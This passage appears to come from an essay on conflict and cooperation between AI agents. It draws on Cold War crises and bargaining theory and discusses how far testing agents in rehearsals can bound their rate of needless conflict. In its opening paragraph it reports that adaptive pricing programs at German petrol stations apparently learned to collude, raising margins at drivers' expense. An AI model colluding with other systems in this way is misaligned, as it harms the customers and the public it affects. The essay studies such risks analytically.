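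Less conflict between agents can also harm others. After many German petrol stations adopted adaptive pricing programs in 2017, profit margins rose by 28% in markets with two competitors. Hammond and colleagues take this as strong evidence that the programs had learned to collude rather than compete, at drivers' expense.

### What a few crises can show about software

A handful of connected Cold War crises is arguably very weak evidence about how AI agents that model each other will behave. The crises also depended on things that software lacks, such as memories of 1941, an approaching election or a general's reluctance to contradict his superior. However, researchers can experiment on agents directly. Zhang and colleagues call for studying them as scientists study animals and people, by observing their behaviour and changing conditions to test explanations.

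This objection is a strong reason not to use the history to estimate how often agents will fight. It is weaker against the bargaining arguments, which assume only that each side has interests and private information. Human psychology may also partly carry over to agents, because language models learn from human writing. Hammond and colleagues mention the habit of treating every negotiation as zero-sum, which models could pick up from their training text.

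Experiments also have limits. If an agent gets through 1,000 independent rehearsals without starting a needless conflict, its owner can be about 95% confident that the true rate of such conflicts is below 0.3%. That is much stronger evidence than six crises can provide, but at a rate of 0.3%, a million negotiations would still produce about 3,000 needless conflicts. The estimate also applies only to the kinds of opponents and situations included in the rehearsals. Israel's model of Egypt, for example, had passed earlier tests but failed when Sadat changed his plan.
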